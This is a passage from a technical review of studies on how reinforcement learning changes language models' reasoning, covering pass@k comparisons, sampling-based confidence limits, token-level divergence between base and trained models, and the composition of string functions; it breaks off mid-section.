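Foster and colleagues show that the number of scores need not depend on the coverage coefficient. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the base model but sends one to the grader only if its features differ enough from those of the responses already scored. It then fits a reward function to the scores and uses that function to choose among further samples from the base model. The number of scores grows with the square of the number of features.

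The number of samples, however, grows with the coverage coefficient, and Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case. Any algorithm in their framework must either score a constant fraction of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that grows with the coefficient, up to a limit set by the penalty and the number of features. Even after training, generating one response from the policy that SpannerSampling returns can take about as many base-model samples as the coefficient, which would be billions for the ten-step problem.

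This seems to conflict with Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's result that the number of scores can itself be exponential, but Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward are a linear function of the features, so every score carries information about responses that the algorithm has not tried. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's hard task, a score of 0 rules out only the response that was scored.

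Under a further assumption, token-level coverage can also replace coverage of whole responses. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coefficient as the largest ratio, over all prefixes, between the optimum's probability of a token and the base model's. This coefficient can be 2 or less while the coefficient for whole responses is 2ᵀ or more. In the ten-step problem it is at most 10, because a token's probability can rise from 0.1 to at most 1. A second algorithm learns the last token first and works backwards, restarting generation from chosen prefixes. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the token-level coefficient, the response length and the other parameters of the problem, even though the grader scores only finished responses.

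An outcome reward can therefore be enough to avoid an exponential number of reward queries. The algorithm requires that the optimum under the penalty is itself a softmax over linear scores at each token. This holds only if the features of a prefix carry enough information about how likely it is to lead to a reward. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's hard task, the features for a hard prompt record the position and the current token, but not whether the earlier tokens were right. The optimum favours the right token after a correct prefix and matches the base model after a wrong one, where no continuation can earn a reward, but no single set of weights on those features can do both.

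## Counting the problems a model solves in thousands of samples

Yue and colleagues counted the problems that base models and their trained versions solved at least once in k samples. The trained models solved more at k = 1, but at large k the base models solved as many or more.

Such a crossing can occur when training makes most problems easier and a few much harder. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. The base model solves 90 of them with probability 0.05 per attempt and never solves the other ten. Training raises the probability to 0.9 on 70 of the 90 and lowers it to 0.0005 on the remaining 20. The expected number of solved problems is then:

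| Samples per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 63.0 |
| 128 | 89.9 | 71.2 |
| 8,192 | 90.0 | 89.7 |

The trained model appears to have lost about 19 problems at 128 samples but almost none at 8,192. The probabilities are the same in every row, so any claim about which problems a model "can" solve has to include the number of samples.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore recommend giving both models the same budget and plotting the whole curve over k. They found that several widely cited gains from reinforcement learning shrink or disappear when budgets, prompts and dataset versions match.

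### Kept, gained, lost and never found

Wu and colleagues made this kind of comparison with many more samples. They compared models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with the same models after reinforcement learning. Most of the starting models had already learned to write long reasoning. ProRL-1.5B-v2, for example, started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

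The problems covered mathematics, science, programming, logic puzzles and short factual questions. Models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters got 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each of the others. The 14-billion-parameter models got half as many, and a pair based on OLMo-2-1B got 256. On some tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, the number of attempts went up to 16,384. All models sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and could write up to 32,768 tokens.

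Each problem then counts as kept if both models solved it at least once, gained if only the trained model did, lost if only the base model did, and never found if neither did.

| Trained model | Samples per problem (mathematics / other) | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
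| Skywork-OR1-7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 256 / none | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but some of both are bound to be sampling noise. Suppose a model has a 1/n chance of solving a problem on each sample. In two runs of n samples each, there is a 47% chance that exactly one run solves the problem, and the comparison would count this as a gain or a loss even though the model hadn't changed.

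Noise of this kind produces equal numbers of gains and losses on average, so an imbalance between them is better evidence than either count alone. Chance would almost never produce a split as uneven as ProRL-1.5B-v2's 48 gains to 175 losses. It would produce a split at least as uneven as Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B's 16 to 23 about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as OLMo-2-1B's about one time in seven. The evidence for a net loss is therefore strong for some recipes and weak for others.

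The counts also depend on how many problems the base model missed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved all 40 problems in the AMC 2023 contest set and all but two of the 500 in MATH500, so training could add at most two problems on these benchmarks. Over all benchmarks, ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 5.7% of the problems its base model had missed and lost 6.8% of those it had solved. The other five models in the table gained a larger share than they lost.

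These shares are also biased, because noise adds similar numbers of problems to both sides. Those numbers make up a larger share of the missed problems, which are the smaller group. Some missed problems may also be impossible to solve by reasoning. With the previous release, ProRL-1.5B-v1, 329 of the 805 problems that neither model solved were short factual questions, where a model that has never learned the fact can only guess.

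The ProRL-1.5B-v1 counts changed between versions of the paper. On 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, an early version listed no gains and three losses, while the newest lists two gains and four losses. On the factual questions, losses rose from 13 to 26. New samples or a different way of checking answers could cause shifts this large. These shifts matter little for a total of 163 losses, but whether any single problem counts as a gain or a loss is much less certain.

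### Verified answers and valid solutions

The paper's wording is now closer to what the experiment measures. In an early version, Wu and colleagues sorted "correct completions" into the four categories, as if they had tracked individual responses, and presented the results as support for their theorems about responses with zero or negligible probability. In the October 2026 version, they classify questions instead, and count a question as solved if at least one response passes verification within the stated budget. They also removed the two theorems stating that training preserves strict and threshold support.

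The counts therefore measure whether a model reaches correct answers. They could not have tested a theorem about whole responses, because almost all responses are so long that their probabilities are too small to detect with 8,192 samples. The count also would not change if a trained model still solved a problem but did so in a way that its base model would almost never write.

A correct answer is also weaker evidence of a valid solution when a model gets thousands of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would find the right one within 8,192 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. Language models don't guess uniformly, and ProRL's base model never found the answer to six of the 30 AIME problems from 2025. Still, a problem counts as solved if even one response reaches the right number through faulty reasoning.

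Grading errors accumulate in the same way. Wu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to judge answers to the factual questions. If a judge wrongly accepted one in a thousand incorrect answers, independently each time, a question that the model always got wrong would still have an 87% chance of passing at least once in 2,048 attempts.

One remedy is to require a valid chain of reasoning as well as a correct answer. According to Tu and colleagues, gains from reinforcement learning often look larger under this stricter score than when only the answer is scored. A base model's rare successes at large k may therefore include more lucky answers than a trained model's. However, the stricter score is still imperfect because a chain that reads well may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

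Formatting can create false gains. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym and usually followed its answer format, but the base model often did not. For example, the base model put spaces between the letters of a palindrome ("k h g a g h k"), or wrote a prime factorisation with exponents when the checker required repeated factors. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more formats before they compared the models. Without these changes, some problems would have counted as gains even though both models had found the answer, because ProRL had learned to format it correctly.

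A similar problem affects questions that a model may decline to answer. Tu and colleagues report that, on a test of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1, which had further reinforcement learning, left 81. A model that attempts more questions can get more right without having learned new facts.

### The threshold that a sampling budget sets

The limit that a run of failures puts on the success probability follows from the number of samples. If one response is correct with probability p, then n independent responses all fail with probability

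(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a limit with 95% confidence, we look for the largest p that would still produce n failures at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up very slightly. For the budgets in these experiments, the limits are:

| Samples without a success | Upper limit on success probability | Roughly one in |
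|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.023 | 43 |
| 256 | 0.012 | 86 |
| 1,024 | 0.0029 | 340 |
| 2,048 | 0.0015 | 680 |
| 4,096 | 0.00073 | 1,400 |
| 8,192 | 0.00037 | 2,700 |
| 16,384 | 0.00018 | 5,500 |

Each experiment effectively uses this limit as its ε, and the limit varies within the results of Wu and colleagues. "Never found" means a probability below about 1.2% for the OLMo models and below 0.037%, a limit 32 times lower, for the 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics. Within a single row of the counts, the limit is four times higher for non-mathematics problems than for mathematics.

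The limit applies to one problem at a time. Among many problems with success probabilities slightly above it, a few would still produce no success. ProRL-1.5B-v1 and its base model failed to solve the same 131 mathematics problems. A limit that holds for all 131 at once with 95% confidence is ln(131/0.05)/8,192, or about 0.001.

Finding a solution also leaves the model's probability of solving the problem uncertain. A single success in 8,192 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any probability between about three in a million and seven in ten thousand. A problem can therefore count as gained whether its probability hardly changed or rose from one in a million to nearly one. Telling these cases apart requires the number of successes.

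All these limits apply to the model with top-p sampling, which discards some tokens, and not to its full softmax.

### Colouring a graph with 20 vertices

One Reasoning Gym task shows how much the verdict depends on the budget. The model receives a graph with 20 vertices and has to give each vertex a colour so that no two connected vertices match. Wu and colleagues measured these success rates:

| Model | Samples per problem | Share of problems solved |
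|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1 | 0.881 |
| Base | 1 | 0.000 |
| Base | 1,024 | 0.406 |
| Base | 4,096 | 0.901 |

With 1,024 samples, the base model fails on most of the problems, and the trained model appears to have learned to solve them. With 4,096 samples, the base model does slightly better than the trained model does with one sample. The early version of the paper called this task a striking example of expanded support.

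If all the problems are equally hard, both large-k results imply that the base model succeeds about once in 1,800 to 2,000 attempts. At that rate, it would solve 6% or 7% of the problems within 128 samples and about 98% or 99% within 8,192. A researcher would therefore classify almost all the problems as gained if they drew 128 samples per problem, but as kept if they drew 8,192. The model's chance of success on one attempt would have risen about 1,600-fold in either case.

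A rise of that size doesn't require the model to learn any step from nothing. Suppose a colouring is correct only if 20 separate choices are all right, and each choice has the same probability of being right if the earlier ones are. That probability is then about 0.69 for the base model and about 0.994 for the trained model. Both are far above any threshold a researcher might use for a single choice.

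Wu and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis to explain gains on this task and two others. The base model may carry out individual operations correctly but seldom combine them into a complete solution, and training may reward the rare responses that get every operation right. They also hypothesize that training makes the model follow the required format more reliably.

### Programs that failed every complete test

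In the graph-colouring task, training could start from the base model's rare successes. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems on which the base model had no successes and tried to train it to solve them with reinforcement learning.

Their main test uses Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. One type of component removes a colour from the front of the tape and sends the robot along a path that depends on that colour. The other type adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing the factories and generated new puzzles, so that models could not have memorised the solutions.

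In the puzzle family called HAS, the factory must accept any robot whose tape contains a given sequence anywhere, such as blue, red, red, red. The family has 742 training problems and 100 test problems. A program counts as fully correct only if it passes every test case. Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of them in 128 attempts per problem.

If a model fails all 128 attempts at a single problem, we can conclude only that its success probability on that problem is probably below 2.3%. The same result on all 100 test problems gives 12,800 failures, which put the average success probability below about 0.023%. A model with the graph-colouring base model's success rate would have produced about six or seven correct programs in 12,800 attempts.

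At a success rate of one in 4,300, the base model would solve up to 85% of the problems within 8,192 samples, so drawing about as many samples as Wu and colleagues did might have placed many of the problems in its threshold support. But the true rate may be much lower, since the evidence establishes only that the base model's successes were rare.

Sun and colleagues first trained with GRPO and a reward of 1 for a fully correct program and 0 for anything else, but the training made no progress. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 programs. Even if one attempt in 4,300 succeeded, fewer than one step in five would contain a correct program.

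They then rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This is still an outcome reward, but it distinguishes between better and worse failures. The score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with the share of fully correct programs still below 0.01%.

Training then switched back to the reward of 1 or 0. Over about the next 450 steps, the model wrote some 346,000 programs, and fewer than 1% were fully correct. The success rate then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved all 100 test problems.

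| Stage | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | All tests passed, or nothing | No progress |
| Warm-up, about 100 steps | Share of tests passed | Score levels off, under 0.01% fully correct |
| First 450 steps or so after the switch | All tests passed, or nothing | Under 1% fully correct |
| After the jump | All tests passed, or nothing | Nearly all fully correct |

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after a long period with little visible progress. An outcome reward can produce this pattern without any sudden discovery. When one program in 10,000 is correct, only about one in 13 training steps of 768 attempts contains a success. Each success makes later ones a little more frequent, so learning speeds up. The ten-step model with a single parameter behaves the same way when it trains only on ten-step tasks.

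### Partial successes to build on

The base model had partial successes on HAS. GRPO could not have raised the score from the start without differences in reward between attempts, so some of the base model's programs must have passed more tests than others.

Sun and colleagues print one of the model's failures, for the sequence blue, red, red, red. The model correctly planned a chain of states that record how much of the sequence has appeared so far. But its program rejects the robot at the first colour that doesn't fit, so it recognises the sequence only at the start of the tape. The program still gives the right result for every tape that lacks the sequence or begins with it. It is close to a solution for START, an easier family of problems where the task is to check whether a tape begins with a given sequence.

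The trained model's program uses the same chain of states but adds paths that resume the search after a mismatch. If the search finds nothing, the program keeps the robot circulating forever, which the rules treat as a rejection. In this example, training added the missing connections to a plan that the base model already had. The complete program still counts as new under a threshold definition, because the base model wrote no correct program in 12,800 attempts.

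With partial credit on a task like this, a program can get a decent score without checking for the sequence, because a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct. This may be one reason the warm-up levelled off long before the programs became correct.

The warm-up failed completely on PREPEND, a harder family in which the factory has to put given colours at the front of the tape. Components can add colours only at the end, so a program has to move the whole original tape behind the new colours, one colour at a time. Programs again passed some of the tests, and the share they passed rose modestly and then stopped rising, but no program ever passed them all.

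Training on easier families first could replace the warm-up for HAS, depending on the families chosen. After a first stage on three basic families, Sun and colleagues trained the model on either REGEX, where the task is to decide whether a tape matches a pattern, or COMPR, where the task is to decide whether the tape, read as a binary number, is large enough. The two families are about equally difficult. The model trained on REGEX went on to reach a near-perfect success rate on HAS, while the success rate of the model trained on COMPR stayed low.

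REGEX and HAS both require a program that tracks a pattern as it reads the tape, whereas COMPR involves comparing numbers. The result therefore fits the view that training on one task improves performance on another through the parameters they share.

Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the long search. Putting earlier successful programs back into later batches made the jump come sooner but slowed learning afterward. Showing the model its failed test cases and letting it continue from there also made the jump come sooner, but made training less stable. Both methods add material that the current model did not just write by itself, so they fall outside the strictly on-policy training that the support theorems describe, but the main result did not depend on them.

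### What transferred to new problems

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used a different task, BouncingSim. The model writes a program that computes where objects bouncing inside one or more polygonal containers will be at a given time. The training data contained 1,000 easy problems from each of six families, which isolate features such as a rotating container, a moving container or gravity. Training rewarded only programs that passed all tests. The success rate on the training problems stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to roughly 70%.

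The trained model did well on new problems at the training difficulty, but its advantage shrank as the containers became tighter and the objects faster:

| Test problems | Fully correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |
| Unseen combinations of two features | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions with perfectly periodic motion | near 0% |

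The combinations are the most relevant result for chaining known steps. For example, after training on moving containers and on gravity separately, the model could write programs for scenes with both, which it had almost never managed before. Sun and colleagues attribute this to how code is structured, since a program can often handle two features by joining the parts that handle each. They contrast it with mathematics problems from their earlier benchmark, OMEGA, where transfer was weak and combining skills may require a new idea.

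These transfer results don't directly extend the finding from HAS. The base model could already solve some of the basic BouncingSim problems, so training needed no partial credit. The results before and after training are also averages over four runs, not counts over thousands of samples. A base model that solved a combined problem once in 2,000 attempts would therefore look the same as one that wouldn't solve it in any practical number of attempts.

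## Comparing the two models token by token

To find which of a model's choices training has changed, and not just which answers it reaches, researchers give the base model and the trained model the same prefix and compare their probabilities for the next token. *Sparse but Critical* makes this comparison at every position of complete responses. Its main base model is Qwen2.5-32B, which it compares with two versions, one trained using DAPO without a KL penalty and the other using SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe based on GRPO. The prefixes come from the trained models' responses to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, with 32 responses per problem.

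The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. If m is the average of the two distributions, (q + π)/2, then

JS(q, π) = ½ KL(q‖m) + ½ KL(π‖m).

JS divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. KL divergence can be infinite when one model gives probability zero to a token the other can produce, which can happen here because the comparison applies top-p sampling with a cutoff of 0.7. Without that cutoff, raising a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.9 and shrinking the others in proportion gives a JS divergence of about 0.2, while raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 gives about 0.003.

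### Where the probabilities change

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The pattern held for estimates of the full distributions, so the top-p cutoff did not create it. Supervised training of the same base model on 42,000 examples changed the distribution at many more positions.

*Sparse but Critical* then looks only at positions where the divergence exceeds 0.1. At about 30% of them, the trained model and the base model had the same first choice, and only the probabilities had changed. Across all positions above the threshold, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The lists of likely candidates also overlapped. For lists of two or more tokens, the SimpleRL model and the base model had over 80% of their candidates in common on average,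 and the DAPO model had slightly fewer in common with the base model.

Some tokens did rise from very low probabilities. About 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, compared with almost none of SimpleRL's. The training recipe seems to matter, because GRPO limits how far one update can raise a token's probability and DAPO loosens that limit. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the looser limit promoted substantially more of these rare tokens than training it with the stricter one.

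Five percent may still amount to several tokens per response. In an experiment on AIME 2025 with the same cutoff of 0.1, the researchers resampled about 326 tokens per response. If 5% of those had a base probability below 0.01, each response would contain about 16 such tokens. *Sparse but Critical* notes that these rare promotions may matter for the gains in reasoning.

### What each model's text leaves out

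Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, made a similar comparison on text written by the base model. They used four pairs of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared each model's most likely token at every position. The two models preferred different tokens at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice had an average rank of 2.1 to 2.4 in the base model's list, so it was usually the base model's second choice. According to the abstract, every such choice was in the base model's top five, but the detailed results include exceptions at 0.01% to 0.12% of all positions, which at the higher rate is about one per 1,000 tokens.

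Each comparison covers only the prefixes that one of the models reaches. In the ten-step problem, the base model writes nine correct steps only once in a billion attempts. Training could raise the probability of the right tenth token from one in a million to near certainty. A comparison on base-model text would almost never include that position.

Text written by the trained model includes that position, but if training has made a valid approach very rare, the trained model hardly ever writes the opening of that approach, so the comparison misses the loss. A finding that few positions change therefore applies only to positions along the paths usually taken by the model that wrote the text.

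### Exchanging tokens between the models

*Sparse but Critical* tests whether the changed positions matter for accuracy by generating a response with two models. One model generates the tokens by default. At each position, the procedure computes the JS divergence between the two models' next-token distributions and uses the other model's token if the divergence exceeds a cutoff. The first model then continues from the combined text. The cutoffs for the Qwen models ranged from 0.03 to 0.1.

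The table gives the number of exchanges needed to bring the default writer roughly to the other model's accuracy. It leaves out exchanges where both models chose the same token.

| Contest and training | Default writer | Tokens exchanged per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
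| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually with the number of exchanges allowed, and the first few already had a measurable effect. In a control with random replacements, accuracy barely improved.

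Some recovery follows from the method itself, because if the trained model chooses the token wherever the two models differ noticeably, the combined writer is close to being the trained model. For a rule that applies a cutoff to KL divergence, *Sparse but Critical* proves that the combined writer's KL divergence from the trained model is at most the cutoff times the expected number of tokens left to the base model. The more informative result is how few tokens the trained model has to supply.

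In their main exchange experiment, Akgül and colleagues replaced the base model's first choice with the trained model's at every position where the two differed. Accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. It had to, because the two models agree everywhere else, so the replacements reproduce the trained model's own response. Their control is more useful because it shows that merely disturbing the base model at these positions does not help. Random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens did no better than the base model alone.

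Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided this identity by letting the base model sample freely wherever the first choices agreed. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO on 120 AIME problems:

| Method | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, then the base model's first choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
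| Trained model's first choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Using the trained model's choices at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the gain. The base model's own top choices helped much less, so most of the benefit did not come from replacing a random sample with a fixed choice. Power sampling, which sharpens the base model's distribution over whole responses without training, brought no consistent gain over the base model's greedy output on these problems, although it had come close to GRPO on easier ones.

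With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed writer solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The mixed writer runs both models at every position, so each attempt takes more compute. Still, the result suggests that much of the gain in accuracy is possible without the trained model's loss of variety.

These experiments are good evidence that the base model can do most of the work between the exchanged tokens. The tokens that differ most include common function words, words that organise the reasoning and some fragments of equations, while digits and operators mostly stay the same, so the trained model is not simply supplying the results of calculations. But it chooses each token based on the whole prefix, and its choices may depend on something the base model has not learned to recognise.

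### The first word of a response

The word "Alright" alone accounted for 35% of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that forced openings recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning, a larger effect. The difference may come from the difficulty of the problems or the models.

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found that openings also partly explain how training on one kind of task affects another. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B either on mathematics or on following explicit instructions, such as using a given word exactly once, and compared the models on text written by the base models. In every combination of model, training and benchmark, the JS divergence was highest at the first token. On AIME problems, it was 10 to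 107 times as high there as in the interior of the response.

Training again mostly reordered the base model's candidate tokens. At the 10% of positions with the largest divergence, the base and trained models shared about seven to nine of their top ten candidates, and 89% to 99% of the trained models' top-ranked tokens were among the base model's top three.

The first token of mathematics responses was an exception after instruction training. The trained models were most likely to begin with "Answer", which had a median rank of 14.5 and an average probability of 1.9% in one base model, and a median rank of 18 and an average probability of 0.4% in the other. In the second model, training therefore made a token from below a 1% cutoff the most likely one.

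Training can promote an unlikely first token because the model samples a first token in every response. A token with probability 0.4% begins about one response in 250, which is often enough for training to reinforce it. A token with the same probability after a rare prefix might never appear in training. The lowest token probability that training can raise therefore depends on how often the model reaches the prefix.

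This small change at the start had large effects on whole responses. During instruction training of Qwen3-8B-Base, the share of mathematics problems on which every sampled attempt failed rose from 20% to 64%. Forcing the trained models to begin with a step-by-step opening recovered some solutions, so training had not simply erased the ability to find them. In the reverse test, which forced the base models to open with an answer, Qwen3-8B-Base solved fewer problems within 32 attempts, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the same number or more. Wei and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so the size of these effects could vary between runs.

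Training on mathematics affected instruction following differently. With Qwen3-8B-Base, success at the first attempt rose by 6.5 percentage points on one benchmark, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. After training, there were more prompts on which the model either succeeded consistently or failed every time.

### More varied tokens, fewer answers

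A model can become less predictable at each token while its final answers become more concentrated, as happened with DAPO-32B. Wu and colleagues measured token-level and answer-level entropy on 32 responses to each mathematics problem. Token-level entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in each response. Answer-level entropy is the entropy of how often each final answer occurred. The table gives averages in nats, before and after reinforcement learning.

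| Trained model | Token-level entropy | Answer-level entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

Token-level entropy can rise while answer-level entropy falls because a response determines its answer, so the entropy of responses splits into two parts:

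H(response) = H(answer) + H(response | answer).

The second part measures how many different ways the model can reach the same answer. It can grow while the first part shrinks.

Suppose a base model writes nine fixed tokens and then one of three equally likely answers. Its answer-level entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and its token-level entropy, averaged over the ten tokens, is 0.11. After training, four of the first nine positions each have two equally likely tokens, but the answer is always the same. Answer-level entropy has fallen to zero, while token-level entropy has risen to 0.28.

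The answer contributes very little to the total entropy of a long response. It accounts for about 0.6 of the roughly 1,450 nats estimated earlier for a DAPO-32B response. We can therefore infer almost nothing from token-level entropy about how many different answers a model gives. Wu and colleagues measured each model on its own text, so the rise in token-level entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the trained model is less certain than the base model after the same prefix.

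Wu and colleagues interpret the concentration of answers as a loss of exploration. It may be partly that, but these problems usually have one correct answer, and a model that always found it would have an answer-level entropy of zero. Training also made the models more accurate on average. ProRL gained 10.9 percentage points and reached 65.4%, while DAPO gained 18.3 points and reached 61.3%. Answer-level entropy alone cannot show whether a model has dropped only wrong answers or has also lost rare correct ones.

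### Twenty likely tokens and one unlikely response

The comparisons support a token-level claim with a threshold for most positions, but not all. After most of the prefixes that researchers examined, training barely changed the probabilities or raised the probability of a token that was already likely under the base model. The exceptions are some of the DAPO-trained model's token choices and the openings of responses after instruction training.

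The same evidence does not support the claim for whole responses. Suppose a response depends on 20 decisive tokens, and training raises the probability of each from 0.3 to 0.9 without changing any others. This multiplies the response's probability by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If the remaining tokens are nearly certain, the base model produces the response about once in 29 billion attempts, and the trained model about once in eight.

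A token-by-token comparison would show nothing unusual in this case. Each decisive token had a probability of 0.3 under the base model, which put it in the top three, because four tokens with that probability would add up to more than 1. In a response of 1,000 tokens, training would have changed 2% of positions. If every prompt were like this one, the token-level likelihood quantile would also look normal, at 0.3.

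Twenty tokens is not many compared with the numbers in the exchange experiments. In *Sparse but Critical*, the base model needed 13 to 280 of the trained model's tokens per response. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the average response had 6,217 tokens, and 4% of that is about 250. If each of those 250 tokens had become 1.5 times as likely, the whole response would be about 10⁴⁴ times as likely.

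Changes too small to notice at any one position can add up over a long response. Raising the probability of each of 1,000 tokens from 0.97 to 0.99 multiplies the response's probability by about 730 million, although the JS divergence at each position is only 0.003. Much of that increase may come from wording that does not affect the answer, so a large change in the probability of one response is not enough to establish a new ability either.

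*Sparse but Critical* describes training as steering the model towards lines of reasoning that are "otherwise accessible to the base model". The results show this for most single tokens, but a response made of accessible tokens can still be too rare to sample. The accuracies in the exchange experiments are averages over all problems, so they don't show whether the base model could have reached the same answers in other ways. Testing that requires many samples from the base model on each problem.

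Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning performs "sparse policy selection, not capability acquisition". This distinction is hard to maintain for tasks that chain known steps, because selecting the right step each time may be the capability the model lacks. This was the case for the small transformer that Huang and colleagues studied.

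## Training on chains of known string functions

Testing whether training can teach a model to choose the next step requires a task where the model has mastered the single steps but has not practised chaining them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a task from 25 functions that each change a string of letters in a fixed way, for example by removing its vowels or doubling every letter. The functions have meaningless names such as func_2, so a model cannot guess from their names what they do. Each problem applies one function, or several nested ones, to a string, and the model has to predict the result.

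In the first of two training stages, Yuan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of a function and had it reason out the output. They kept the correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and trained the model on these edited examples, so it had to memorise what each function does. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model, which is therefore the base model here.

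The second stage used GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward was 1 for the right string and 0 otherwise, and the prompts omitted the function definitions. One model was trained on single functions, another on chains of two, and a third on an even mix. Yuan and colleagues divided the functions into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other. Each model had learned the test functions in the first stage but never used them during reinforcement learning.

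### Accuracy by depth

After training on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, but fewer than 25% of chains of two and almost none of the longer chains. If it had applied each function as reliably within a chain, it would have solved about 81% of chains of two and 73% of chains of three.

Training on chains of two had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from about 1% to 15% on chains of four, although training never included a chain longer than two. Going from three functions to four cut the base model's accuracy by about four-fifths and the trained model's by about half.

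Yuan and colleagues also tried a supervised method, rejection fine-tuning, on the same chains of two functions. They sampled responses from the model, kept the correct ones, and trained the model to predict them token by token, repeating this for several rounds.

| Second-stage training | Chains of two | Chains of three | Chains of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0 | near 0 |
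| Reinforcement learning on chains of two | 64% | 27% | about 15% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on chains of two | 15% | at most 2.6% | well below 15% |

The size of this difference is surprising, because policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline also amounts to supervised training on correct samples. GRPO differs in that it draws new samples after every update and penalises failures. The penalties may matter here because faulty reasoning can still produce the right string. For example, one function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so a response that skips it on "abc" can still be correct. Both methods reinforce such a response, but only GRPO penalises skipping a function when that gives a wrong answer. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

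In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found a similar difference on a task where the model rewrites strings of symbols and a program can check every step. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved early, then levelled off, and produced many invalid shortcuts. With reinforcement learning, it first became more reliable at single rewrites and then combined them into valid larger ones.

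### One chain in full

In one of the test problems that Yuan and colleagues print, the model must find func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). func_2 removes vowels, func_14 doubles each letter, and func_10 alternates lower and upper case. The table lists what a correct response has to do. "Known" marks an operation the model learned in the first stage, and "new" marks a choice that never came up when each problem had only one function.

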